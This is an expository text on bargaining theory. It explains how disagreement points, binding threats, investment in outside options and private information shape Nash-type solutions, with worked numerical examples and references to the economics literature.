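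The egalitarian solution always satisfies Thomson's stronger axiom, but with the equal-pay law it does so wastefully. It gives each party a gain of about 47, so the first supplier gets about 127 and the second gets 47. The law entitles the second supplier to 127 as well, so the second supplier would have to throw away 80. The second supplier and the manufacturer each lose about 53 compared with the original 100. Bossert proves that, for three or more parties, the egalitarian solution is the only one that shares losses equally in this way and also meets standard requirements of continuity, individual rationality and a weak form of efficiency.

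Peters and van Damme (1991), in *Characterizing the Nash and Raiffa Bargaining Solutions by Disagreement Point Axioms*, use changes in the disagreement point to derive Nash's solution without the independence axiom. Their main axiom, *disagreement point convexity*, requires the solution to stay the same when the disagreement point moves part of the way towards it. For the two firms, the point halfway between (60, 40) and (110, 90) is (85, 65), and the formula still gives 110 and 90.

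To see the appeal of this axiom, suppose that if the firms' talks fail, there is an even chance that an arbitrator will impose the 110 and 90 they were about to agree on. Otherwise they will get 60 and 40, so their expected payoffs without a deal are 85 and 65. It would be odd if the chance of an arbitrator imposing that split made them choose a different one.

Nash's solution to the tariff problem also passes. Moving the disagreement point from (0, 0) halfway to (0.577, 0.667) leaves the solution unchanged. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution fails. It gives each side 0.618 from (0, 0), but about 0.600 and 0.640 from the halfway point, (0.309, 0.309). The move changes the parties' best possible payoffs by different amounts, so the solution no longer gives them equal gains.

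Peters and van Damme combine this axiom with scale invariance, symmetry, efficiency and two technical conditions. De Clippel later replaced all the others with *midpoint domination*, which requires the solution to give each party at least its average payoff from a coin toss where the winner takes the whole gain from agreement.

1. Take any solution that satisfies both axioms, and move the disagreement point almost all the way towards it. Disagreement point convexity keeps the solution in place.
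2. The part of the frontier that both parties would still accept is now very short, so it is nearly straight.
3. On a straight frontier, the average result of the coin toss is itself efficient. Midpoint domination therefore leaves only that point, where the parties' gains are equal once we convert them at the frontier's rate of exchange.
4. The original disagreement point lies on the same straight line through the solution, so the ratio of the gains is the same from there. This is Harsanyi's condition, and only Nash's solution meets it.

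The egalitarian solution also satisfies disagreement point convexity, since moving towards an agreement with equal gains leaves the remaining gains equal. It fails midpoint domination because whether gains are equal depends on the units. *Disagreement point axioms and the egalitarian bargaining solution* (2011) combines a version of the convexity axiom with the requirement that a party's payoff always falls when another's disagreement payoff rises. Together with other conditions, these lead to weighted versions of the egalitarian solution. The requirement excludes Nash's solution, under which Jack's payoff in the barter does not fall when Bill's alternative improves from 12 to 14.

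### Dividing in proportion to the disagreement payoffs

People sometimes propose dividing the whole total in the ratio of d1 to d2, so that

x1 = V × d1/(d1 + d2).

Splitting the total in proportion to disagreement payoffs gives the two firms 120 and 80 instead of 110 and 90. Each firm doubles what it could have earned alone, so their percentage gains are equal, whereas Nash's solution with equal weights makes their gains in money equal. The proportional rule is equivalent to the Nash formula with a bargaining weight of d1/(d1 + d2) for firm 1, which is 0.6 here, so improving a firm's alternative also increases its weight. Starting from disagreement payoffs of (60, 40), one more unit of firm 1's disagreement payoff raises its final payoff by about 0.8, and one more unit of firm 2's lowers firm 1's final payoff by about 1.2.

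The proportional rule makes sense when the disagreement payoffs measure what each side contributes. If two investors put 60 and 40 into a fund that doubles in value, and every pound earned the same return, 120 and 80 is the natural division. But disagreement payoffs often have little to do with contributions. A supplier with no other customers has a disagreement payoff of zero, so it would get nothing, even if its part were essential to the product. Tiny disagreement payoffs can also determine the whole split. With a total of 200, payoffs of 0.06 and 0.04 still give 120 and 80, and if party 2's 0.04 fell to zero, party 1 would get the entire 200. If both disagreement payoffs are zero, the rule gives no answer, and if one is negative, it can give one party more than the total.

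Proportional division also requires a meaningful zero point. For the car worth 5,000 to its owner and 8,000 to a buyer, the proportional price is 8,000 if the total includes only the car, and 6,000 if it also includes the buyer's savings of 10,000. Nash's formula with equal weights gives 6,500 either way.

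## When the parties can change the disagreement point

Under the Nash solution, a party generally does better when its own disagreement payoff is higher or the other side's is lower. Both parties therefore have a reason to change the disagreement point before they bargain, either by threatening harm, as when a union prepares a strike, or by improving their own alternatives, as when a supplier looks for other customers.

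### Nash's threat game

Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended his 1950 theory to cases in which each party can hurt the other, using a model that works in stages.

1. Each party independently chooses a threat, which is an action it will take if the talks fail, and binds itself to that action. It can also bind itself to a lottery over several actions.
2. The two threats together determine what each party would get without a deal. This pair of payoffs is the threat point.
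3. The parties bargain, and the Nash solution divides the total with the threat point as the disagreement point.
4. If they fail to agree, each has to carry out its threat.

The parties look ahead to the split when they choose their threats. With transferable payoffs and equal weights, party 1 will get (V + d1 − d2)/2 and party 2 will get the rest. The threats don't affect V, so party 1 wants to maximize d1 − d2 and party 2 wants to minimize it. The choice of threats is therefore a zero-sum game over d1 − d2, although both parties gain from the deal that follows.

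Suppose the total is 10, and each party can either wait or fight if the talks fail. Fighting might mean a lawsuit or a trade embargo.

| If the talks fail | (d1, d2) | d1 − d2 | Gain from agreement | Split of the 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both wait | (3, 3) | 0 | 4 | 5 and 5 |
| Only party 2 fights | (1, 2) | −1 | 7 | 4.5 and 5.5 |
| Only party 1 fights | (2, 0) | 2 | 8 | 6 and 4 |
| Both fight | (0, −1) | 1 | 11 | 5.5 and 4.5 |

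If the talks fail, each party does best to wait, because fighting lowers its payoff by 1 whatever the other side does. If neither can commit in advance, the disagreement point is (3, 3) and they split the total 5–5.

Binding threats change this. If party 1 fought, it would lose 1 and party 2 would lose 3, so threatening to fight raises d1 − d2 by 2 and gets party 1 an extra 1 in the deal. If party 2 fought, it would lose 1 and party 1 would lose 2, so its threat gets it an extra 0.5. Each party therefore does best to threaten a fight, whatever the other threatens. The threat point is then (0, −1), and the parties agree on 5.5 for party 1 and 4.5 for party 2. Neither has to carry out its threat, which would have hurt it too. Party 2 would prefer a ban on all threats, which would give it 5, but it would get only 4 if it alone gave up its threat.

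The threats also increase the parties' joint loss if talks fail, from 4 at (3, 3) to 11 at (0, −1). This does no harm in Nash's model, where the parties always agree. But suppose the talks have a fixed chance p of collapsing by accident. Party 1 can then expect 5(1 − p) + 3p if neither side makes threats and 5.5(1 − p) if both do. It prefers mutual threats only if p is below one in seven.

With unequal weights, the parties compete over (1 − α)d1 − αd2 instead. If a threat would reduce party 1's disagreement payoff by c and party 2's by h, it improves party 1's deal when αh is greater than (1 − α)c. With equal weights, a threat helps the party making it if it would hurt the other side more. If party 1 has a weight of 0.8, it gains from any threat that would hurt it less than four times as much as it would hurt party 2. Party 2 would need a threat that hurts party 1 more than four times as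 much as itself, so it would no longer threaten to fight.

### Reaching the same split from axioms

Nash also derived the solution from axioms. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, restates the two that concern threats. The first is that removing some of a party's possible threats never helps that party. The second is that both parties can always be limited to one threat each in some way that doesn't make party 1 better off, and in some possibly different way that doesn't make party 2 better off.

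Together with the ordinary Nash solution for fixed threats, these axioms determine the split in the example.

1. Suppose party 1 can only threaten to fight. If we also limit party 2 to a single threat, party 1 gets 6 or 5.5. By the second axiom, at least one of these is no more than party 1 was getting before we limited party 2, so party 1 was getting at least 5.5.
2. Now let party 1 threaten to wait as well. By the first axiom, this cannot hurt it, so it still gets at least 5.5.
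3. The same argument for party 2 shows that it gets at least 4.5.
4. These two minimums add up to the whole total of 10, so the parties get exactly 5.5 and 4.5.

The first axiom fits Nash's model because a party there can already bind itself to any action, so losing the other options gives it no further advantage. The axiom can seem odd because a negotiator sometimes does gain by losing an option, as when a general burns the bridge behind an army.

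*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011) calculates the result quickly by splitting each pair of payoffs into half its sum and half its difference. Both parties want the largest possible sum, and they compete over the difference. In the example above, half the largest sum is 5 and half the difference at the threat point is 0.5, so the parties get 5 + 0.5 = 5.5 and 5 − 0.5 = 4.5.

In the paper's own example, party 1's first action leads to payoffs of (120, 40) or (240, 200), depending on what party 2 does, and its second action leads to (600, 80) or (300, 100). The largest sum is 680, or 340 each if split equally. The best threats lead to (300, 100). Half the difference between those payoffs is 100, so party 1 gets 100 more than an equal share and party 2 gets 100 less, which gives them 440 and 240. The ability to make binding threats doesn't change this result, because the best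 threats are also what each party would do for its own benefit if there were no deal.

Kalai and Kalai (2013), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, found that all the major threat-based solutions, including those of Nash, Harsanyi, Raiffa and Selten, coincide for two fully informed parties with transferable payoffs. An analyst who accepts threats as the starting point therefore doesn't have to choose among them. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, extended the approach to any number of parties and to parties with private information.

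### Why the threats have to bind

If nothing forces party 1 to fight once the talks have failed, it will wait. Party 2 can work this out beforehand, ignore the threat and insist on 5. Nash recognised this difficulty, remarking that "to execute the threat will not be something A would want to do". *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994) quotes this remark and points out that his 1953 model needs an umpire who enforces commitments as well as contracts.

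Few real negotiators have such an umpire. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture first given in 1959, Ellsberg (1968) argues that threats are usually somewhat implausible because carrying them out is costly or irrational, so the threatener has to make them plausible enough. Schelling points out in *The Art of Commitment* that the other side may not believe even a sincere announcement.

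A party can try to create its own umpire. Party 1 could deposit 2 with a third person, who would keep the money if the talks failed and party 1 did not fight. Party 1 would then lose less by fighting than by waiting. But if the talks did fail, party 1 could offer the third person 0.5 to return the deposit and let it wait. Both would prefer this, because party 1 would save 1 by not fighting and the third person would get 0.5 instead of nothing. If party 2 foresees such an arrangement, it won't believe the threat to fight. This kind of commitment works only if no one is both able and willing to release the party from it.

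### Threats that the parties carry out during the talks

Commitment is less of a problem when a party can carry out the threatened action while the talks continue. Two countries negotiating a trade treaty, for example, are already setting their own tariffs.

Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, model negotiations in which every period each party makes a demand and takes an action that affects both sides' payoffs. Either can accept the other's demand at any time, which creates a binding contract. If each party is certain that the other is rational, the model allows a wide range of splits.

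Abreu and Pearce then add a small chance that each party is stubborn and will follow a fixed plan whatever happens. A stubborn party might demand its payoff from Nash's threat game and keep carrying out Nash's threat until the other side gives in. A rational party can imitate a stubborn one, so the talks become a contest over who gives in first.

We can apply their formula to the earlier example by treating its figures as yearly payoffs and using an interest rate of 5 per cent. Suppose party 1 demands 5.5, party 2 demands 5, and both fight in the meantime. Party 2 is getting −1 and could have 4.5 by giving in. It holds out in the hope of getting 5. For party 2 to be indifferent between giving in and holding out, party 1 must be likely to give in at a yearly rate of

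0.05 × (4.5 + 1)/(5 − 4.5) = 0.55.

Party 1 is getting 0, could have 5 and hopes for 5.5, so the matching rate for party 2 is 0.05 × 5/0.5 = 0.50. Since a rational party 1 would give in at the higher rate, party 1 gains a reputation for stubbornness faster by holding out. To offset this, party 2 must sometimes give in at the start. As the chance that either side is truly stubborn approaches zero, the probability that party 2 gives in immediately approaches one.

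If party 1 demanded 5.5 but waited peacefully while party 2 still fought, the yearly payoffs during the talks would be (1, 2). The rates would then be 0.25 for party 1 and 0.40 for party 2, so party 1 would be under pressure to give in. Nash's threat is therefore useful in these talks even though no umpire enforces it.

The convergence can be slow when the demands are close together. If each side in the first case has a one-in-a-million chance of being stubborn, party 2 gives in immediately only about 72 per cent of the time. But this matters little because the two demands differ by only 0.5.

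Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, strengthen the case for the solution. Nash had suggested how to choose among the equilibria of the two-stage game but did not pursue the idea. Abreu and Pearce develop it, then apply similar reasoning to repeated play with contracts. They consider enforcing threats "much less problematic" in repeated play.

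The result still depends on the parties being able to sign a binding contract at the end. Without one, many outcomes remain possible even when the parties care about their reputations. A party also gains nothing by appearing stubborn if the other side has an outside option better than the offer, because the other side would leave rather than give in.

### Starting from a point without threats

An analyst who doubts that the parties can bind themselves to their threats can use the equilibrium without threats as the disagreement point. In that equilibrium, each party does what is best for itself, given what the other does. In the example it is (3, 3).

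Treutlein compares this baseline with Nash's threat point in a study of cooperation between agents who are too far apart to communicate. He objects to the threat point because people often can't commit to an action they would later regret, and because an agreement based on threats may be coerced. He thinks rational agents should refuse to give in to coercion, so they should not measure their gains from a deal against a point an opponent created by threatening them.

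Threats can leave a party worse off than if it had never bargained. In one of Treutlein's examples, both parties would get 3 in the equilibrium without threats. One party can threaten an action that would make it lose 1 and the other lose 6, and in the resulting deal the threatened party gets 2.5. The same happens in the fight-or-wait example if the total is 6.5. A deal without threats gives each party 3.25. With threats, party 1 gets 3.75 and party 2 gets 2.75, which is less than the 3 party 2 would have had if both had waited.

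Refusing to give in is also hard to make credible. If party 1 is bound to fight, party 2 gets at most 0 without a deal. When the total is 10 and party 2 has made no threat of its own, it could get 4 by agreeing, so it would have to bind itself to turn down a deal it would want to accept. A policy of refusing threats makes most sense for someone who bargains often and can build a reputation for refusing.

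The baseline without threats also becomes less convincing when there are more than two parties. In another of Treutlein's examples, three parties get 5, 5 and 15 if each pursues its own aims. If the first two cooperate, they get 8 each and the third gets 5. They would not join a three-way deal that gave either less than 8, but no possible deal gives them 8 each and the third party 15. The equilibrium point overstates what the third party can count on, because it ignores that the other two could cooperate.

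Treutlein suggests assuming that the others may cooperate in whatever way suits them, even if this hurts the party left out, but will not harm it out of spite. The disagreement point in the example then becomes (5, 5, 5). This is more realistic for the third party, but the first two would still do better by leaving together than by accepting Nash's solution. The three can mix the payoffs (8, 8, 5) with (6, 6, 17), and Nash's solution from the new point is (7, 7, 11).

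Diffractor's *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* proposes "kinder" fallback points that would make the split depend less on threats, but calls the question still open.

Which disagreement point to use depends partly on the purpose. To predict a deal, an analyst should find out what the parties can commit to doing and what they are already doing during the talks. An arbitrator has more reason than an analyst to ignore threats, because counting them would reward a party for being able to do harm.

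### When the conflict also divides the gain

In both approaches so far, the conflict affects only the disagreement point, and a separate bargaining weight determines how the remaining gain is divided. Esteban and Sákovics (2008), in *A theory of agreements in the shadow of conflict*, object that whatever makes a party strong in a fight also makes it strong in the talks, so the conflict should determine the weight as well.

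In one example, two siblings are dividing an inheritance of 10 euros. If they went to court, they would lose 7 euros to costs, and the stronger sibling would get 2 and the weaker 1. Nash's solution with equal weights gives each of them half of the 7 euros they save by agreeing, so the stronger sibling gets 5.5 in total and the weaker 4.5.

Esteban and Sákovics instead suppose that the siblings first agree to guarantee each other the 2 and the 1. Only 7 euros are now in dispute. A court battle over those 7 would again leave something for each sibling, so they can guarantee those amounts too, and continue until nothing is left to dispute. If the siblings always keep two-tenths and one-tenth of whatever they fight over, the stronger one gets

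2 + 1.4 + 0.98 + … = 2/(1 − 0.7) = 6.67,

and the weaker one gets 3.33. This is the Nash solution with a bargaining weight of two-thirds. It also matches the rule of dividing the total in proportion to the disagreement payoffs, but only because the siblings' payoffs from conflict keep the same ratio as the stakes shrink.

The argument relies on a single axiom, that removing agreements that are worse for someone than conflict should not change the outcome. Nash's independence axiom applies a similar idea to a fixed disagreement point, but here the disagreement point moves each time the stakes shrink. As long as something is still in dispute, a fight over it would give at least one party more than the worst agreement still possible for that party, so more agreements are ruled out and the process continues. If the outcome of conflict also changes smoothly with the stakes, only one efficient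 agreement remains.

This reasoning requires a partial agreement to survive a fight over the rest. Esteban and Sákovics point out that countries at war sometimes agree to spare civilian targets and opponents in a lawsuit may settle part of it before trial. The reasoning also depends on how the cost of conflict changes with the stakes. Suppose a court would award 70 per cent to the stronger sibling, and legal fees are 5 euros for the stronger sibling and 2 for the weaker one, however much is in dispute. The first fight is still worth 2 euros to the stronger sibling and 1 to the weaker one. A fight over the remaining 7 euros would be worth 4.9 − 5 = −0.1 to the stronger sibling and 2.1 − 2 = 0.1 to the weaker one. The stronger sibling would no longer want to go to court, and the conflict would provide almost no guidance on how to split the remaining money.

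The method suits disputes between parties who can't avoid each other, such as neighbouring countries. It does not apply to an ordinary sale, because once a buyer walks out of the shop, there is no continuing conflict in which one side's strength could show.

### Spending on better alternatives

A party can also improve its position without threatening anyone. Suppose again that two firms have a total of 200 to divide and a disagreement point of (60, 40). Before the talks, each can pay 10 to find a better alternative, which raises its own disagreement payoff by 30. With equal weights, a firm's share of the deal rises by half of that increase, so it gets 15 more for a cost of 10.

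| Who invests | (d1, d2) | Gain from agreement | Split of the 200 | Payoffs after the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (60, 40) | 100 | 110 and 90 | 110 and 90 |
| Only party 1 | (90, 40) | 70 | 125 and 75 | 115 and 75 |
| Only party 2 | (60, 70) | 70 | 95 and 105 | 95 and 95 |
| Both | (90, 70) | 40 | 110 and 90 | 100 and 80 |

Each firm is 5 better off if it invests, whatever the other does. When both invest, the effects cancel out, so the split stays at 110 and 90, and each firm has spent 10 on an alternative it will not use.

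The race also shrinks the gain from agreement from 100 to 40. Suppose each party can pay another 10 to raise its disagreement payoff by another 30. Both again have a reason to do so. If only party 2 invested, for instance, party 1 would get 95 in a deal, but if it also invested, it could get 120 without a deal. After both have invested, the disagreement point is (120, 100). These payoffs add up to 220, more than the total, so no deal is possible.

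The firms now take their alternatives and have 100 and 80 left after paying 20 each. That is the best they can do at this stage, but their joint payoff is 180, and they could have had 200 by agreeing at the start and spending nothing. The incentive to invest also becomes stronger near the point where the firms would no longer make a deal, because a firm that still expects a deal gets only half of any increase in its disagreement payoff, while a firm that expects to leave gets all of it.

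Spending on the ability to fight can be wasteful and still leave deals that both sides prefer to fighting. Suppose the two people who can divide $100, or fight over it at a cost of $20 each, can buy weapons beforehand. Each person's chance of winning equals their share of the total spending on weapons, as in a standard contest model that Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980. If the first person's chance of winning is p, the disagreement payoffs are 100p − 20 and 100(1 − p) − 20, and Nash's solution gives the first person 100p.

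If the other person spends e, the first person therefore chooses their own spending, s, to maximise 100s/(s + e) − s. The best choice satisfies 100e/(s + e)² = 1. If both spend the same amount, each spends $25. They then divide the money equally, but together they have spent half its value on weapons they never use. Their disagreement payoffs still add up to $60, so a deal remains possible however much they spend.

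Whether a firm gains by improving its alternative depends on the kind of alternative. The firms' 60 and 40 could be outside options that act only as floors, with a deadlock worth nothing to either firm. In that case, the firm with 60 gains nothing by raising it to 90, because it already gets 100 from the deal.

Some spending on alternatives also insures a firm against the talks collapsing by accident, since a firm that has paid 10 would then get the extra 30. The two firms are jointly better off investing once each if the chance of collapse is more than one in three. Below that level, they do better to sign a contract before either invests, or to agree not to look for alternatives while they negotiate. An agreement not to look works only if each firm can check that the other is keeping to it, since either could gain 5 by investing in secret and revealing its better alternative once the talks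 begin.

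## When a party does not know the other's disagreement payoff

A firm that can secretly look for a better alternative can also falsely claim to have found one. Suppose the two firms both know they have 200 to divide, but each knows only its own disagreement payoff, 60 for firm 1 and 40 for firm 2. They agree to announce their payoffs and apply Nash's formula with equal weights. If firm 2 is honest and firm 1 announces 100, firm 1 gets 130 instead of 110. Firm 2 has the same incentive to exaggerate. If each adds 60 to its true figure, the announced figures total 220 and a deal looks impossible, although the true figures total only 100. Neither firm can check the true total, because each knows only its own figure.

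Talks can also fail without any lies. Suppose Mohan values Aruna's house at £70,000 and can make one final offer. He thinks her minimum is equally likely to be anything from £40,000 to £80,000. A higher offer makes a sale more likely, but he overpays if she would have taken less. His best offer is £55,000, halfway between the lowest possible minimum and his own value. If her minimum is £60,000, she refuses, and they miss out on a joint gain of £10,000. On his estimate, the offer fails in half of the cases where a sale would benefit both of them.

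### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

Better rules, such as a mediator, several rounds of offers or a penalty for walking out, might prevent some of these failures. But Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that under fairly general conditions no rules can prevent all of them.

- One seller has a single indivisible object, and there is one buyer.
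- Each knows what the object is worth to them, and knows only the probabilities of the other's possible values. The two values are statistically independent.
- Each value can fall anywhere in some interval, and the two intervals overlap, so nobody can be sure in advance whether a sale makes sense.
- Both parties are indifferent to risk, and an extra pound is worth the same to them with or without the object.
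- Nobody else puts money in.

The theorem concerns a buyer and a seller who each know their own value for an object but not the other's. If both act in their own interest and can refuse to take part once they know their own value, no procedure can ensure that they trade whenever the buyer values the object more and never otherwise.

The proof covers every possible procedure by using the *revelation principle*. For any procedure, a broker could ask each party for their value in confidence, work out what the parties would have done in that procedure, and carry out the result. If a party could gain by lying to the broker, they could also have gained by behaving differently in the original procedure, but they had already chosen their best strategy there. So it is enough to study brokers to whom both parties want to tell the truth.

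Suppose the seller's value c and the buyer's value v are each equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The seller keeps c without a sale, so c is the seller's disagreement payoff. The buyer's value can also be described through a disagreement payoff. Suppose everyone knows that the object is worth 1 to the buyer, but only the buyer knows the price v of getting another one elsewhere. The total is then 1, and the buyer's disagreement payoff is 1 − v. The two disagreement payoffs add up to less than the total exactly when v is greater than c.

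1. The broker has to arrange a sale whenever v is greater than c. A buyer who reports 0.5 therefore gets the object half of the time.
2. A buyer whose value is 0.6 could report 0.5. This buyer would get the same terms as an honest buyer at 0.5, but the object is worth 0.1 more to them, so they would be 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 better off. To keep them honest, the broker must leave them at least that much better off than a buyer at 0.5.
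3. Adding up such steps from 0 to v, and making them very small, shows that a buyer with value v must expect a gain of at least v²/2. Averaged over all buyers, this is 1/6.
4. The same reasoning applies to a seller who might exaggerate c, and gives another 1/6.
5. The broker therefore has to hand out gains of 1/3. But v is greater than c half of the time, by 1/3 on average, so the sales produce only 1/6.

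The missing 1/6 is the smallest subsidy that would make honest and fully efficient trade possible. Myerson and Satterthwaite find that, in general, this subsidy is the integral of F1(t)(1 − F2(t)) over the overlap of the two intervals, where F1(t) is the chance that the seller's value is below t and 1 − F2(t) is the chance that the buyer's is above it. Both factors are positive inside the overlap, so some subsidy is needed whenever the intervals overlap.

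The theorem fails without the assumption that values can fall anywhere in an interval. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's counterexample, the seller's value is equally likely to be 1 or 4, and the buyer's is equally likely to be 0 or 3. If the price is fixed at 2 and either side may refuse it, every worthwhile sale takes place.

Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet had already found procedures that are efficient and need no subsidy, but some people who know their own value would expect to lose by taking part. Parties could accept such a procedure if they signed up before learning their values, which is an argument for agreeing early on how to settle later disputes.

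### How many deals fail in the standard case

Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed a simple procedure in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983). The seller and buyer each write down a price. If the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the average of the two, and otherwise they don't trade. When c and v are evenly spread between 0 and 1, this game has an equilibrium in which

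seller's price = 2c/3 + 1/4 and buyer's price = 2v/3 + 1/12.

If the buyer follows the strategy above, the buyer's prices are spread evenly between 1/12 and 3/4. When the seller raises a price s slightly, the sale price rises by half as much whenever the buyer has named more than s, a range of length 3/4 − s. But the seller loses the sales where the buyer named almost exactly s, each of which was worth s − c to the seller. At the best price these effects balance, so (3/4 − s)/2 = s − c, which gives s = 2c/3 + 1/4. The seller's prices then run from 1/4 to 11/12, so the corresponding condition for the buyer's price b is (b − 1/4)/2 = v − b, which gives b = 2v/3 + 1/12.

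A sale happens when the buyer's offer, 2v/3 + 1/12, is at least the seller's asking price, 2c/3 + 1/4, which is true when v − c is at least 1/4. If c = 0.5 and v = 0.7, the seller asks for 0.583 and the buyer offers 0.55, so they don't trade and miss out on a combined gain of 0.2.

If we plot all pairs of c and v in a square with sides of 1, those with v − c of at least 1/4 form a right-angled triangle with two sides of 3/4. Its area is (3/4)²/2 = 9/32, so about 28 per cent of pairs trade, compared with the 50 per cent who could gain from it. To find the expected gain, write g for v − c. Values of g between 0 and 1 have density 1 − g, so the expected gain is the integral of g(1 − g) from 1/4 to 1:

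(1/2 − 1/3) − (1/32 − 1/192) = 9/64.

| | Every worthwhile sale | Sealed prices |
|---|---|---|
| Condition for a sale | v > c | v ≥ c + 1/4 |
| Share of pairs who trade | 1/2 | 9/32 |
| Expected gain per pair | 1/6 | 9/64 |
| Average gain when they trade | 1/3 | 1/2 |

So 44 per cent of the worthwhile sales fail, but the parties lose only 16 per cent of the possible gain, because the sales that fail are the ones that would have produced the smallest gains.

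No other rules would do better on average. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that under any procedure, the average gap between v and c among pairs who trade must be at least 1/2. Dropping the sales with the smallest gaps raises that average from 1/3 with the least loss in gains from trade. If we drop every gap below k, the remaining gaps average k + (1 − k)/3, which reaches 1/2 when k is 1/4.

But the parties may do much worse, because the game has many other equilibria. If the seller always asks for 1 and the buyer always offers 0, neither can gain by changing alone, and they never trade. *Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989) describes two infinite families of equilibria whose efficiency ranges from the best attainable level down to zero, and calls this discouraging for anyone hoping to use the procedure. In the eight laboratory experiments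 of *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*, however, subjects captured a large part of the possible gains and behaved roughly as the straight-line strategies predict.

Buyers and sellers also miss worthwhile deals in ordinary haggling. Freyberger and Larsen (2024) estimate from eBay's records of offers and counteroffers that, for the median product, 37 per cent of negotiations fail even when the buyer values the good more than the seller does. That is close to the 44 per cent above, though eBay's rules and its users' values are quite different from those in the example.

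The inefficiency in the theorem can shrink or disappear under other conditions. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that two parties can trade efficiently if they are risk-averse enough, or if their wealth affects their valuations strongly enough. Other work cited in their paper shows that the inefficiency shrinks as the number of buyers and sellers grows.

### When everyone knows that a deal is possible

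In the theorem, part of the difficulty is that the parties don't know whether they should trade at all. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (van Damme and Lang, 2022) studies bargaining without that uncertainty. The two parties know the possible agreements and know that some agreement is better for both than none, so only their disagreement payoffs are private.

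Two firms with 200 to divide can always reach a deal if everyone knows that neither can get more than 80 elsewhere, because an equal split gives each of them 100. But a procedure that always produces a deal can't give a firm more for having a better alternative. If a firm got 120 when its alternative was worth 80 and 90 when it was worth 20, it would say 80 even when the true figure was 20.

If the two disagreement payoffs are independent, a mediator who relies on the parties' reports obviously can't give a party a larger expected share for having a better alternative. Van Damme and Lang prove that comparing the two reports to catch lies doesn't help when the disagreement payoffs are related, provided that payoffs are transferable and every combination of disagreement payoffs is possible. The parties always divide the same total, so one side's gain from its choice of report is the other's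 loss. Each side can choose its reports to guarantee itself a certain expected share, and the two guaranteed shares add up to the total. Each party therefore expects exactly its guaranteed share, whatever its alternative is. The result can fail with three parties.

If the other side can't verify a party's alternative to a deal, a better alternative brings a larger share only if the talks sometimes fail. This qualifies Roger Fisher and William Ury's famous advice in *Getting to Yes*, "The better your BATNA, the greater your power," where BATNA stands for best alternative to a negotiated agreement.

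Suppose firm 2's disagreement payoff is known to be 40, and firm 1's is either 20 or 80. With full information, Nash's solution would give firm 1 either 90 or 120. To give 120 to a firm that reports 80, the procedure has to make that report risky. If the talks collapse with probability q after the report, a firm whose disagreement payoff is really 20 expects 120(1 − q) + 20q from lying. Once q reaches 0.3, this is no better than the 90 it would get by reporting honestly. A firm whose disagreement payoff really is 80 then expects 108, so it will accept the risk. In that case, the firms have a 30 per cent chance of losing a deal that would have gained them 80 in total.

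Van Damme and Lang doubt that parties could stick to such a procedure. After talks collapse, both firms know they could still gain from a deal, so they have good reason to start talking again. If firm 1 expects this, the risk of collapse no longer deters it from lying.

Even a long negotiation may not reveal a party's private information, as Hwang (2013) shows in *A Theory of Bargaining Deadlock*. An entrepreneur is selling a company to an equity fund that can't judge its quality, and a competitor who can judge it may make an offer at any time. If the entrepreneur refuses the fund's price, the fund has reason to think that the company is good. But the longer the entrepreneur stays in the talks, the more reason the fund has to think that the company is bad, since the owner of a good company would have taken the competitor's offer if one had come. In Hwang's equilibrium the two inferences cancel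 out, so the fund learns nothing and keeps choosing between the same two prices, usually the lower one, until the talks suddenly end.

### When neither party knows

Sometimes neither party knows what will happen without a deal, as when two litigants are waiting for a judge's ruling. Thomson and Chun (1990), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Disagreement Points*, and several later papers address how a solution should treat this case. Bossert and Peters (1999), in *Efficient Solutions to Bargaining Problems with Uncertain Disagreement Points*, describe a central condition in this work, *disagreement point concavity*, which requires that both parties do at least as well by settling now, based on their expected disagreement payoffs, as by waiting until the uncertainty is resolved.

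Suppose a ruling next month will make firm 1's alternative worth either 20 or 100, with equal probability, while firm 2's stays at 40. If they settle now, firm 1's expected alternative is 60 and the split is 110 and 90. If they wait, the split will be 90 and 110 if firm 1's alternative is worth 20, or 130 and 70 if it is worth 100, which also averages to 110 and 90. With transferable payoffs and fixed weights, the formula is linear in d1 and d2, so waiting does not change the average split, and any loss from delay is a reason to settle now.

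That is true only if a deal is worthwhile however the ruling turns out. If the ruling could make firm 1's alternative worth 0 or 180, settling now gives the firms 125 and 75. If they wait, they either split the 200 as 80 and 120 or take their alternatives of 180 and 40. They average 130 and 80, so both do better by waiting, or by signing a contract that lets firm 1 leave if the ruling favors it.

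Without transfers, Nash's solution doesn't always meet the condition. In the tariff negotiation, suppose the country's disagreement payoff is equally likely to turn out to be 0 or 0.5, and the Union's is 0. Settling now gives the country 0.667, but waiting gives it 0.672 on average. The Union would rather settle now. Under the egalitarian solution, which gives both sides equal gains, both would prefer to settle now. *Axioms concerning uncertain disagreement points in 2-person bargaining problems* (Chun, 2021) uses other conditions of this kind to derive a family of solutions that includes Nash's and the egalitarian solution.

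### When a party is wrong about its alternative

A firm that wrongly believes it could get 120 elsewhere is harder to deal with than one that is bluffing. A bluffing firm knows that a deal is worth having and may give way as a deadline approaches, whereas a mistaken firm leaves and discovers its error too late. According to CRInfo, Guy and Heidi Burgess therefore prefer the term *estimated* alternatives to agreement. They note that both sides in a dispute may expect to win in court or in a war, even when one is clearly weaker.

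People also misjudge what they deserve. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments in which bargainers judge fairness in their own favour because they weigh the evidence selectively. This bias causes talks to fail, and correcting it beforehand makes failure less common.

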